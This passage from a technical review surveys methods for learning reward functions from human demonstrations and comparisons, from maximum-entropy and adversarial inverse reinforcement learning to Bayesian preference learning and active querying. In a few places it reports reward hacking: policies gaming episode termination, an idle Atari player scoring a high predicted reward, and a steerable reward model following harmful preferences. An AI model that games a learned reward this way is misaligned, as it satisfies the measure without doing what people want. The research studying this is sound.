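They also compared the two on a simulated pursuit game in which three players moved around a four-by-four grid. Each player wanted to meet some of the others and avoid the rest, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 20% and 100%. The models learned from five sequences of 40 time steps and predicted the players' actions in a sixth. Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted better across six versions of the game. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), also applied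 the principle to real behaviour, including weeks of recorded pedestrian movement indoors.

### Rewards that a weighted sum cannot express

Solving the soft Bellman equations takes as much computation as the backward pass and also requires the transition probabilities. This is feasible for a city's road network but not for a robot arm with seven joints, whose state includes an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each of these 14 numbers into just ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. Nobody can list the arm's useful features with much confidence either.

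Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the features. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a description of a state and returns its reward. The training signal comes from the chain rule. Raising the reward of one state by a small amount changes the log-likelihood in proportion to

(visits in the demonstrations) − (visits the model expects).

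Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, then converts this difference at each state into a change to the network's weights. With a linear reward, the same calculation gives the difference in feature counts. A network loses one advantage of the linear method, because the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be concave.

One of their tests used a grid with each square randomly coloured red or blue. A square's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine squares in the block around it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A linear reward cannot express this rule, because turning one more square blue always changes the total by the same amount. From 128 demonstrations, a network with two hidden layers reconstructed the reward map with high accuracy, while the linear method failed. A method based on Gaussian processes, which assumes that similar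 surroundings earn similar rewards, needed many more demonstrations. On an easier grid with smoother rewards, the Gaussian process method did well from a few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it.

The demonstrations were synthetic, with 30% of the actions chosen at random to imitate human error. The method handles a wider range of rewards, but it still computes the expected visits exactly, so it can't handle larger environments than before.

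### Estimating the partition function from samples

Importance sampling replaces the sum over all trajectories with an average over a few. Draw trajectories from any convenient distribution q that can produce all of them, and divide each exponentiated reward by the probability of drawing that trajectory. The average of these ratios is an estimate of Z:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ), summing over M sampled trajectories,

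where R(τ) is the reward of the whole trajectory. The same ratios, used as weights, give an estimate of the expected feature counts.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on q. In the fitted example of the robot with three routes, the exponentiated rewards are 1/3 for going through the hazard, 2 for going round and 1 for staying put, so Z = 10/3. If q picks routes uniformly, the three possible ratios are 1, 6 and 3. Their average is Z, but a single draw can be far off. If q picks routes with the model's own probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, every ratio is exactly 10/3, so one draw is enough. When there are a huge number of trajectories, sampling from a poor q may miss nearly all of the good ones and badly underestimate Z. The ideal q depends on the reward, which is unknown.

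*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) improves q and the reward together. The robot runs its current controller, and the method uses the resulting samples to estimate Z and update a neural-network reward. A few steps of reinforcement learning then move the controller towards trajectories that score higher under the new reward, which brings q closer to the ideal. Because the samples come from the robot itself, the method does not need the transition probabilities.

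They tested it on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after people had moved its arm through each task 25 to 30 times.

| Task | Earlier sampling method | Guided cost learning | New controller trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The earlier method used a fixed q. The reward for placing the plate was hard to write by hand, and the team's attempt made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the pouring task, the robot never succeeded when a linear reward replaced the neural network.

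The last column matters most for anyone who wants the reward itself. In the pouring task, the controller produced during learning usually worked, but the finished reward worked poorly for training a new one. Finn and colleagues explain that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to fit only the region around the demonstrations. They suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward, which is sensible if the goal is to complete the task but gives up on finding out what the demonstrator wanted. They also had to add assumptions to make the reward learnable, such as a preference for rewards that rise steadily during a successful demonstration.

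### Adversarial training

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a contest between two learners. A discriminator looks at a state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. A policy tries to behave so that the discriminator cannot tell. Ordinary discriminators end up useless as rewards, since once the policy matches the expert they return one half for everything. Fu and colleagues therefore gave theirs a particular form:

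D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here π(a | s) is the current policy's probability for the action, which the program already knows, and the function f is the only part that the discriminator learns. Rearranging gives D/(1 − D) = exp f(s, a) / π(a | s). The policy's training signal is the logarithm of this ratio:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The last term, averaged over the policy's own actions, is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximises f plus entropy, with f as the reward, and no step requires Z.

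When the policy matches the expert, D is one half, so exp f(s, a) equals the expert's probability for the action. Then f(s, a) = log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage. This is a valid reward for the original environment, but it mixes what the expert values with how the environment works. In the robot example, the operator sets off 70% of the time and stays put 30% of the time, so f is higher for setting off by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Neither action gives a reward itself, and setting off is better only because of what the robot can do next. If a barrier later blocked both ways past the spill, f would still be higher for setting off.

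To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb the value of future opportunities, leaving g as the reward. They proved that g then equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. Gleave and Toyer show that a grid on which every move leads to a neighbouring square fails the connection requirement, but meets it if the player can also stay in place. They could not establish whether the standard simulated robots meet the requirement.

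The main test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of it running, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy that had only learned to copy the demonstrations scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward still worked on the changed body, but substantially less well than the true reward.

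Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On another simulated runner, the half-cheetah, the restricted version scored 891.9 and a version whose reward could depend on actions scored 1,839.8. In both cases the demonstrations came from a program trained on the true reward, so these scores do not measure how well the method handles human mistakes.

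High scores can also come from a flaw in the test. Many simulated tasks stop when the robot falls over, and Gleave and Toyer warn that programs often assign zero reward to everything after that point. If the learned reward is positive everywhere, the policy learns to prolong the episode. In the simulated one-legged hopper, a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping, even though nothing has been learned from the expert. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on tasks of fixed length.

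The methods that handle the largest problems are still weak when outcomes are random. Guided cost learning uses the deterministic formula, so it makes the same error about luck when chance plays a large part. The adversarial method can start from maximum causal entropy, but the proof that it recovers the reward holds only in a deterministic environment. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer thought that a large-scale method derived directly from maximum causal entropy would probably be more stable than either.

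## Bayesian inference of reward weights from comparisons

The methods described so far return one reward function, even when others fit the demonstrations almost as well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead assigns a probability to every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir motivate this approach with the example of an expert who prefers an action that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the preference.

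Their likelihood is the action-based model of choice, which judges each action by its best continuation, Q*, here multiplied by β. If the expert follows a fixed policy and is not still learning, her choices are independent given the reward, and their probabilities multiply:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [exp(βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(sᵢ, b))],

where i runs over the observed choices and b over the actions available in each state.

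The prior P(R) can encode information about the rewards. If most states probably earn almost nothing, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. For a dungeon game, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. They also prove that when the observer knows an optimal expert's whole policy, Ng and Russell's tie-breaking method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, so the method contains an assumption about which rewards are plausible.

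### Sampling the posterior

The formula gives the relative probability of any two rewards, but computing the probability of each one requires a sum over all rewards, which is usually infeasible. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the sum. Ramachandran and Amir's version takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward at random and moves there if the neighbour is more probable than the current reward. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current reward's, a ratio in which the unknown sum cancels. Over a long walk, the share of time spent at each reward approaches its posterior probability, so the visited rewards serve as a sample from the posterior.

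Computing Q* takes the most work because each proposed reward poses a new planning problem. The algorithm saves work by starting from the optimal policy for the current reward, which usually needs only small corrections. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts who were not quite optimal. Its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method. But for an Atari video game, a much larger problem, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that a single sample would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

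A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, so the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward also has the highest expected reward under the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. The mean is therefore enough for someone who only wants the best average result, though it can be far from the most probable reward when the posterior has several peaks. The full posterior is useful for judging how badly a policy might do if a less probable reward is the true one, and for deciding what further evidence is worth collecting.

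### The Bradley–Terry posterior

Comparisons remove the planning problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ over τ₂ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·(f(τ₁) − f(τ₂)))).

For each answer i, let dᵢ be the feature counts of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. The posterior over the reward weights is then

P(θ | answers) ∝ P(θ) × Πᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·dᵢ)).

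Evaluating a candidate θ takes one dot product per answer and doesn't require an optimal policy, transition probabilities or a sum over trajectories. The logarithm of each likelihood factor is concave in θ, so with a uniform or Gaussian prior the posterior has no separate peaks. The examples below again set β to 1.

Answers can also be processed one at a time, with the posterior after each answer serving as the prior for the next. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives this as a reason to use the Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model for comparative judgement in education, where the choice of each new comparison depends on the results of earlier ones.

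Suppose the observer of the robot with three routes knows that the progress weight is 1 and considers hazard weights θ₂ of −1, −3 and −10 equally likely. The observer asks the operator to compare route A, which cuts through the hazard and makes 2 units of progress, with route B, which goes round it and makes 1, and the operator prefers B. The reward of B minus that of A is −1 − θ₂, which is 0, 2 and 9 for the three candidate weights.

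| Hazard weight | Prior | Probability of answering "B" | Posterior after one "B" | Posterior after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.9999 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

An operator with a hazard weight of −1 would be indifferent between A and B, so five answers in a row for B nearly rule that weight out. They do much less to separate −3 from −10, because B is the likely answer under both. Each further B multiplies the odds of −10 against −3 by only 1.14. The odds never stop rising, though, and if the prior allowed more negative weights, the estimate would keep drifting towards them. The calculation also assumes that the operator judges afresh each time. If the operator remembers the first answer and repeats it, the five answers provide little more evidence than one.

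Suppose a new route, D, makes 5 units of progress and crosses one hazard. After a single answer, the most probable hazard weight is −10, which makes D worth −5, much worse than staying put. But there is a 58% chance that the weight is −1 or −3, which would make D worth 4 or 2. D's average reward over the posterior is −0.52, so staying put is still slightly better on average, but one more answer could easily change the decision, which looks clear-cut if we use only the single estimate of −10.

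With three candidates, the observer can calculate every probability, but ten weights with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, so the usual solution is again a random walk. After one answer in this example, a walk at −3 moves to a proposed value of −1 with probability 0.50/0.88 = 57%, and always moves to a proposed value of −10. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant that adapts the size and direction of its proposals to the samples collected so far. Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian distribution takes less computation and needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it fits poorly when the answers limit a weight on only one side.

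### Choosing the next question

Since an answer carries at most one bit, the choice of question matters. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the question that removes the most volume. When an answer arrives, the posterior calculation multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of that answer, and before rescaling the total falls below one. The amount lost is the volume removed. For a question with two possible answers, its expected value is

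1 − p₁² − p₂²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the candidate weights. It is highest, at 0.5, when the two answers are equally likely. Their method also designs the trajectories itself, within the limits of what the car or robot can do. In a driving simulation, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that chose questions without regard to the posterior or could not design trajectories.

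In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified a flaw in the volume removal criterion. Comparing two identical trajectories always produces a 50–50 answer, so it removes the maximum possible volume. But the observer learns nothing, because the answer halves every candidate's probability and rescaling doubles it again. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before finding this useless one.

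They maximise information gain instead, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ).

The first term measures how unsure the questioner is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be if θ were known. The table shows both criteria for the robot example before any answers have come in.

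| Question | Probability of choosing the first option if the hazard weight is −1, −3 or −10 | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or an identical B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B or C (stay put) | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.39 | 0 |
| B or A | 0.50, 0.88, 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| A or C | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| D or C | 0.98, 0.88, 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

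Volume removal ranks "B or C" above "B or A", although neither B nor C crosses the hazard, so the answer to "B or C" cannot depend on the hazard weight. The questioner is unsure how the operator will answer either "A or C" or "B or an identical B", but only "A or C" is informative, because its answer depends on the hazard weight and the other question is a tie under every weight. The best question uses route D, which the observer had to invent. An operator with a weight of −10 would almost certainly reject D, and one with either of the other weights would probably accept it.

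A question teaches the robot little if each candidate reward predicts the answer barely better than a guess, even when the predictions differ. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 is better than 5.1 divides the candidate speeds in half, but a person can't see the difference. Information gain avoids this question because it subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the reward were known from the robot's current uncertainty about the answer, and here the two are almost equal.

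The method picks the most informative next question without planning later ones. Bıyık and colleagues show that, with a fixed list of possible questions, it gathers within 5% of the information from the best sequence if it can ask about three times as many questions as that sequence contains. They also prove that, if each question carries a penalty measured on the same scale as information, it is best to stop when no remaining question would provide more information than its penalty.

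In their simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier and, in the two simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour learned from them. The samples were small, but the results agree with the theory.

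In the driving simulation, Katz and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain produced a strange comparison between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer gives some information about collisions and lanes but little about how the person likes to drive. Katz and colleagues instead pick two sets of reward weights that are both plausible and far apart, find the best trajectory for each, and ask the person which trajectory is better.

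*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents a related method for cases where each trial uses substantial resources and the learner should behave well while it learns. The learner samples two rewards from the posterior, plans for each, and obtains a comparison of the two resulting trajectories. While the posterior is wide, the trajectories tend to differ, so the comparison is informative. As the posterior narrows, both trajectories approach the best behaviour. Novoseller and colleagues proved that the average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero over time. Their proof replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line, so it does not cover the model used here.

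### Learned features and Bayesian reward extrapolation

All of these calculations take the features as given. Katz and colleagues asked 15 drivers 100 questions each and trained a neural network on the answers to supply one extra feature. The extra feature improved predictions of 75 further answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues drop the weighted sum and place a probability distribution directly over reward functions.

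Neither approach was designed for inputs such as raw video. Brown and colleagues' method for video, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), first trains a neural network to summarise each screen of a game in 64 numbers. Most of the training tasks, such as predicting the next screen or working out which action led from one screen to another, need no information about rewards. The method then freezes the network and uses the 64 numbers as features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the program computes each trajectory's feature counts once and reuses them for every candidate set of weights. With 66 comparisons among 12 demonstrations, a laptop produced 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes.

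Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games in 2020. They hid the score from the learner and trained new agents on the inferred reward. T-REX, an earlier method, uses the same kind of comparisons but returns a single estimate of the reward rather than a distribution.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
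| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

With the mean reward, Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three. In the Enduro row, the most probable reward did much worse than the mean reward. However, the comparisons came from the true game scores rather than from people, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method handles human error.

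Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX on small grid problems with more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked.

The spread of the posterior also showed that a high predicted reward was unreliable, which a single estimate could not have shown. Brown and colleagues evaluated a Beam Rider player that does nothing, which keeps the game running until it times out. The inferred reward was slightly positive at most steps, so this player had a mean predicted reward of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary players, even though its true score was zero. But the fifth percentile of its predicted reward, the level exceeded under 95% of the posterior samples, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best ordinary player.

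The same check was less helpful in Breakout. A player that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0, higher than the weakest ordinary player's. A very good player with a true score of 401 had a fifth percentile of −370, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. A low fifth percentile therefore indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be good or bad. Adding one trajectory from each of the two players to the ranking corrected both errors. The good player's fifth percentile rose to 289 and the idle player's mean fell to −5.

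### Posteriors for neural reward models

Bayesian REX infers a posterior only over the weights on its frozen features, so the posterior may be narrow and wrong if the features omit something that matters. Some recent methods model uncertainty in more than the weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, treats both the features and the final weights of a language model's reward model as random. Randomness in the features represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and randomness in the weights represents uncertainty about what people value overall.

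A full posterior over a neural network's weights is usually too large to store. Even a Gaussian approximation for a small network with 5,000 weights needs a covariance matrix with 25 million entries. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. They find these directions by training the network briefly on a few comparisons and recording how its weights change. An extended Kalman filter then updates the Gaussian after each answer. It approximates the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate, so each update is a short calculation that doesn't revisit old answers.

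Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, chosen by information gain. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted unseen answers as well as or better than four other Bayesian methods. It ran about five times as fast as training several networks separately and more than 40 times as fast as sampling only the last layer. Policies trained on the inferred rewards performed about equally well for all the methods, so its advantage was needing fewer questions and less computing time. The answers in the main tests came from a program that follows the Bradley–Terry model. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced human answers, no method predicted them well. They attribute this to differences between people, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it has only one peak. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for the largest reward models.

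Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place the distribution on the choice probability itself. Their reward model is a language model that reads some example comparisons before it judges a new pair of responses. It then gives each new response a utility and a confidence. The difference in utilities determines the average probability that the first response is better, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the confidences determine how narrow the distribution around that average is. The network learns to output this distribution directly, so it does not need to sample when it is used.

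The training objective penalizes moving away from a uniform distribution, and this penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. With Hong and colleagues' settings, the training loss is lowest when the preferred response's chance of winning is 92% given one example and 99% given eight. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling as this probability approaches 100%. In a test with 32 examples, some with reversed labels, the penalty reduced the average gap between the share of reversed examples and the share of reversed judgements from 0.25 to 0.10.

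On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without examples, so the advantage is adaptability more than accuracy. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the adaptive model followed those preferences too, up to 89% of the time.

The third approach again uses a short list of weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, train one version of a language model for each of 16 to 29 measures of quality and blend the versions to suit a particular user. They infer the user's reward weights from comparisons, using a Bradley–Terry likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, and use the posterior mean as the weights in the blend. Most of the users were language models playing a role. After 100 comparisons, these users preferred the personalised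 blend to an equal blend in 91.7% of decided cases for summaries of radiology reports, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories.

With the same 100 answers, maximum likelihood did even better than the Bayesian method. Users preferred the blend based on maximum-likelihood weights in 72%, 55% and 57% of decided cases. One likely reason is that the prior pulls the posterior mean towards equal weights. However, the Bayesian weights varied less from one set of answers to another, and they came with intervals. In simulations that followed the method's assumptions, the 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and accurate. With more than a dozen weights to estimate, 25 answers had barely narrowed the range of plausible values.

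## One model of choice behind both methods

The likelihood of a demonstration and the likelihood of a comparison both come from the Boltzmann choice model, applied to different sets of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this form into a general recipe for learning a reward from human behaviour. The observer specifies the set of options C that the person chose from and a grounding function ψ, which turns each option into a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories, so that the option has a reward. The person then picks option c with probability

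P(c | θ) = exp(β × average reward of ψ(c)) / Σ exp(β × average reward of ψ(c′)), summing over all c′ in C.

For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have carried out. For a comparison, C contains the two trajectories in the question. In both cases the options are already trajectories, so the grounding leaves them unchanged. The model also covers behaviour that nobody intends as an answer, such as switching a robot off. The person's options are to switch the robot off or leave it alone. Switching it off stands for the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is until the end, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The act is therefore a comparison between those two trajectories.

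Jeon and colleagues derive the choice formula from the idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's average reward is ε below the best available reward. Of all the distributions over options with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and a larger ε means a smaller β. This derivation fixes the average reward, whereas Ziebart and colleagues fixed the average feature counts. Under the weights fitted to the robot operator's ten choices, routes A, B and C have rewards of −1.10, 0.69 and 0. The operator's average reward is 0.31, which is 0.39 less than always taking B would give, so ε is 0.39.

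### From all trajectories to two

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the maximum-entropy distribution by conditioning. Start from P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), and suppose an observer learns only that the trajectory was either τ₁ or τ₂. The probability that it was τ₁ is

P(τ₁) / (P(τ₁) + P(τ₂)) = exp(θ·f(τ₁)) / (exp(θ·f(τ₁)) + exp(θ·f(τ₂))).

Z(θ) divides every term on the left, so it cancels. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by exp(θ·f(τ₁)) gives

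1 / (1 + exp(−θ·(f(τ₁) − f(τ₂)))),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

We can check this with the ten demonstrations. The fitted model gives route B a probability of 60% and route A 10%, so B's share of the trajectories that follow either route is 0.6/0.7 = 6/7, or 86%. With the same weights, B's reward exceeds A's by −0.69 + 2.48 = 1.79, which is log 6, and the logistic function of log 6 is also 6/7.

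The two likelihoods have the same gradient as well. For demonstrations it is observed minus expected feature counts. If the only options are a preferred trajectory with feature counts f₁ and another with f₂, and the model gives the preferred one a probability p, the gradient becomes

f₁ − (p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂) = (1 − p)(f₁ − f₂).

An answer that the model already expected hardly changes the weights, and a surprising answer changes them a lot.

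The proof concerns a single probability distribution. To apply it to people, we must assume that someone comparing two trajectories chooses as they would when demonstrating if only those two were available. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, justify this assumption by the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that Boltzmann choice has this property by construction. Human choices may not have it. In the route experiment by Bobu and colleagues, adding similar routes on one side barely changed how many people went the other way.

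The step also requires the same β and the same reward in both situations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a β of 0.02 for demonstrations in most of its experiments and a β of 1 for answers to comparison questions, because steering a robot arm well is much harder than judging which of two movements is better. The paper also cites a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. In that case, demonstrations and comparisons would lead to different reward weights no matter how much data the observer collected.

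### Kind of data and kind of estimate

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian preference learning differ in the data they use and in what they return, and a method can change one of these without changing the other.

| | Single best estimate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning |
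| Comparisons | T-REX; standard reward models for language models | Active preference-based learning; Bayesian REX |

Adding a prior to the maximum-entropy likelihood gives a posterior. With N demonstrations whose average feature counts are f̄,

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × exp(N × (θ·f̄ − log Z(θ))).

With a uniform prior, the peak of this posterior is the usual maximum-entropy estimate. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the peak is the estimate you get by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Ramachandran and Amir's version belongs in the same cell of the table but uses the action-based likelihood.

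### Where the equivalence stops

The action-based likelihood does not reduce to Bradley–Terry when the choice is restricted to two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a variant of their recipe in which the options are actions and Q* replaces the reward. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the action-based model gives route 1 a probability of 25% and route 3 a probability of 50%. Conditioning on those two routes gives route 1 a probability of one third, but Bradley–Terry gives it one half because the rewards are equal. An observer who used the action-based likelihood for demonstrations and Bradley–Terry for comparisons would be using two different models of the same person.

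Chance in the environment causes a larger discrepancy. In the earlier gamble, a win is worth 3 and the safe option 1. If a person compares a recording of a win with one of the safe option, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will choose the win 88% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the same person takes the gamble only 12% of the time and wins half of those gambles, so wins make up just 6% of the trajectories that are either a win or the safe option. The person accounts for the risk of losing when deciding whether to gamble, but a recording of a win doesn't show that risk. Asking them to compare the gamble itself with the safe option removes the discrepancy, because the choice formula then uses the gamble's average reward and gives the same 12%.

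The list of options can cause errors even when nothing is random. In a comparison the person can see both options, but for a demonstration the observer has to guess what the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose the observer knows about route D, which makes 5 units of progress and crosses one hazard, but the operator has never thought of it. If the observer fits the same ten choices with D on the list, the progress weight falls from 0.69 to 0 and the hazard weight changes from −2.48 to −2.20. The operator now seems not to care about progress, only because the fit treats D as a route they rejected.

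### What one demonstration and one comparison reveal

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparisons and demonstrations with a robot that crosses a grid with a rug on it. The unknown weights are for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If the person never makes mistakes, a comparison gives one inequality, which for a linear reward cuts the space of possible weights with a plane. Preferring a trajectory round the rug to one across it rules out weights that make the rug attractive. It doesn't constrain the weight for the goal, because both trajectories end there. A demonstration of going round the rug gives an inequality for every alternative trajectory. Some alternatives never reach the goal and others graze the rug, so the demonstration also rules out weights that make the goal unattractive or dirt desirable.

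Even when people make mistakes, a demonstration is one choice rather than a separate answer about each alternative. How much it reveals depends on what the alternatives were. For example, suppose again that an observer knows the operator's progress weight is 1 and thinks hazard weights of −1, −3 and −10 are equally likely.

| Evidence | Expected information about the hazard weight (bits) |
|---|---|
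| One demonstration, chosen from A, B and C | 0.19 |
| One demonstration, chosen from A, B, C and D | 0.58 |
| One comparison, "B or A?" | 0.22 |
| One comparison, "D or C?" | 0.72 |

A well-chosen question is better than a demonstration here because there are so few routes. A choice among n options can convey at most log₂ n bits, so a comparison can convey only one bit, while a driver's choice among 3.5 billion routes can convey almost 32.

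Jeon and colleagues simulated learning on 25-by-25 grids, with a reward that depended on each square's colour, to find out whether demonstrations or comparisons are more useful at each stage. At each of ten steps, their program requested whichever it predicted would narrow down the reward more. Averaged over 50 true rewards, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later. Combining the two led to smaller losses on new grids than demonstrations alone and took fewer steps than comparisons alone. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment does not test what happens when demonstrations are clumsy.

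### Combining the two

If the person's choices are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply:

P(θ | all data) ∝ P(θ) × Πᵢ P(choice i | θ, Cᵢ, βᵢ),

where each choice has its own set of options and its own β. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built a method called DemPref on this idea. Demonstrations produce a rough posterior over the weights, which then serves as the prior for actively chosen comparisons.

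Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on a simulated car, a lunar lander and a robot arm, and measured how closely the direction of the inferred weights matched that of the true ones. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref did as well as comparisons alone did with 30 on the car, 35 on the lander and 20 on the arm. On the arm, three demonstrations gave a worse estimate than one, though still a better estimate than none. They explain that good demonstrations are hard to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the prior on the wrong weights.

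Another weakness of their published formula for the prior is that it multiplies exp(β θ·f(τ)) over the demonstrations but leaves out the partition function Z(θ). Bıyık and colleagues repeat this omission. Z(θ) cancels when we compare two trajectories under the same weights, but not when we compare two sets of weights. Applied to the robot operator's ten choices, the formula favours weights that make 0.8θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ large, so it treats hazards as slightly desirable because the operator crossed one. Without Z(θ), it doesn't account for how many hazards they could have crossed. A small β for demonstrations keeps this error small, and later comparisons can correct it.

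Palan and colleagues compared DemPref with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in a study with 15 people and a real robot arm. Participants wanted the arm to reach a goal, stay low and avoid a block. They gave the Bayesian system five demonstrations, and gave DemPref one demonstration and 15 answers to its questions. They judged that the arm trained with DemPref did the task significantly better, and significantly more of them would choose DemPref again. They did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because it took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

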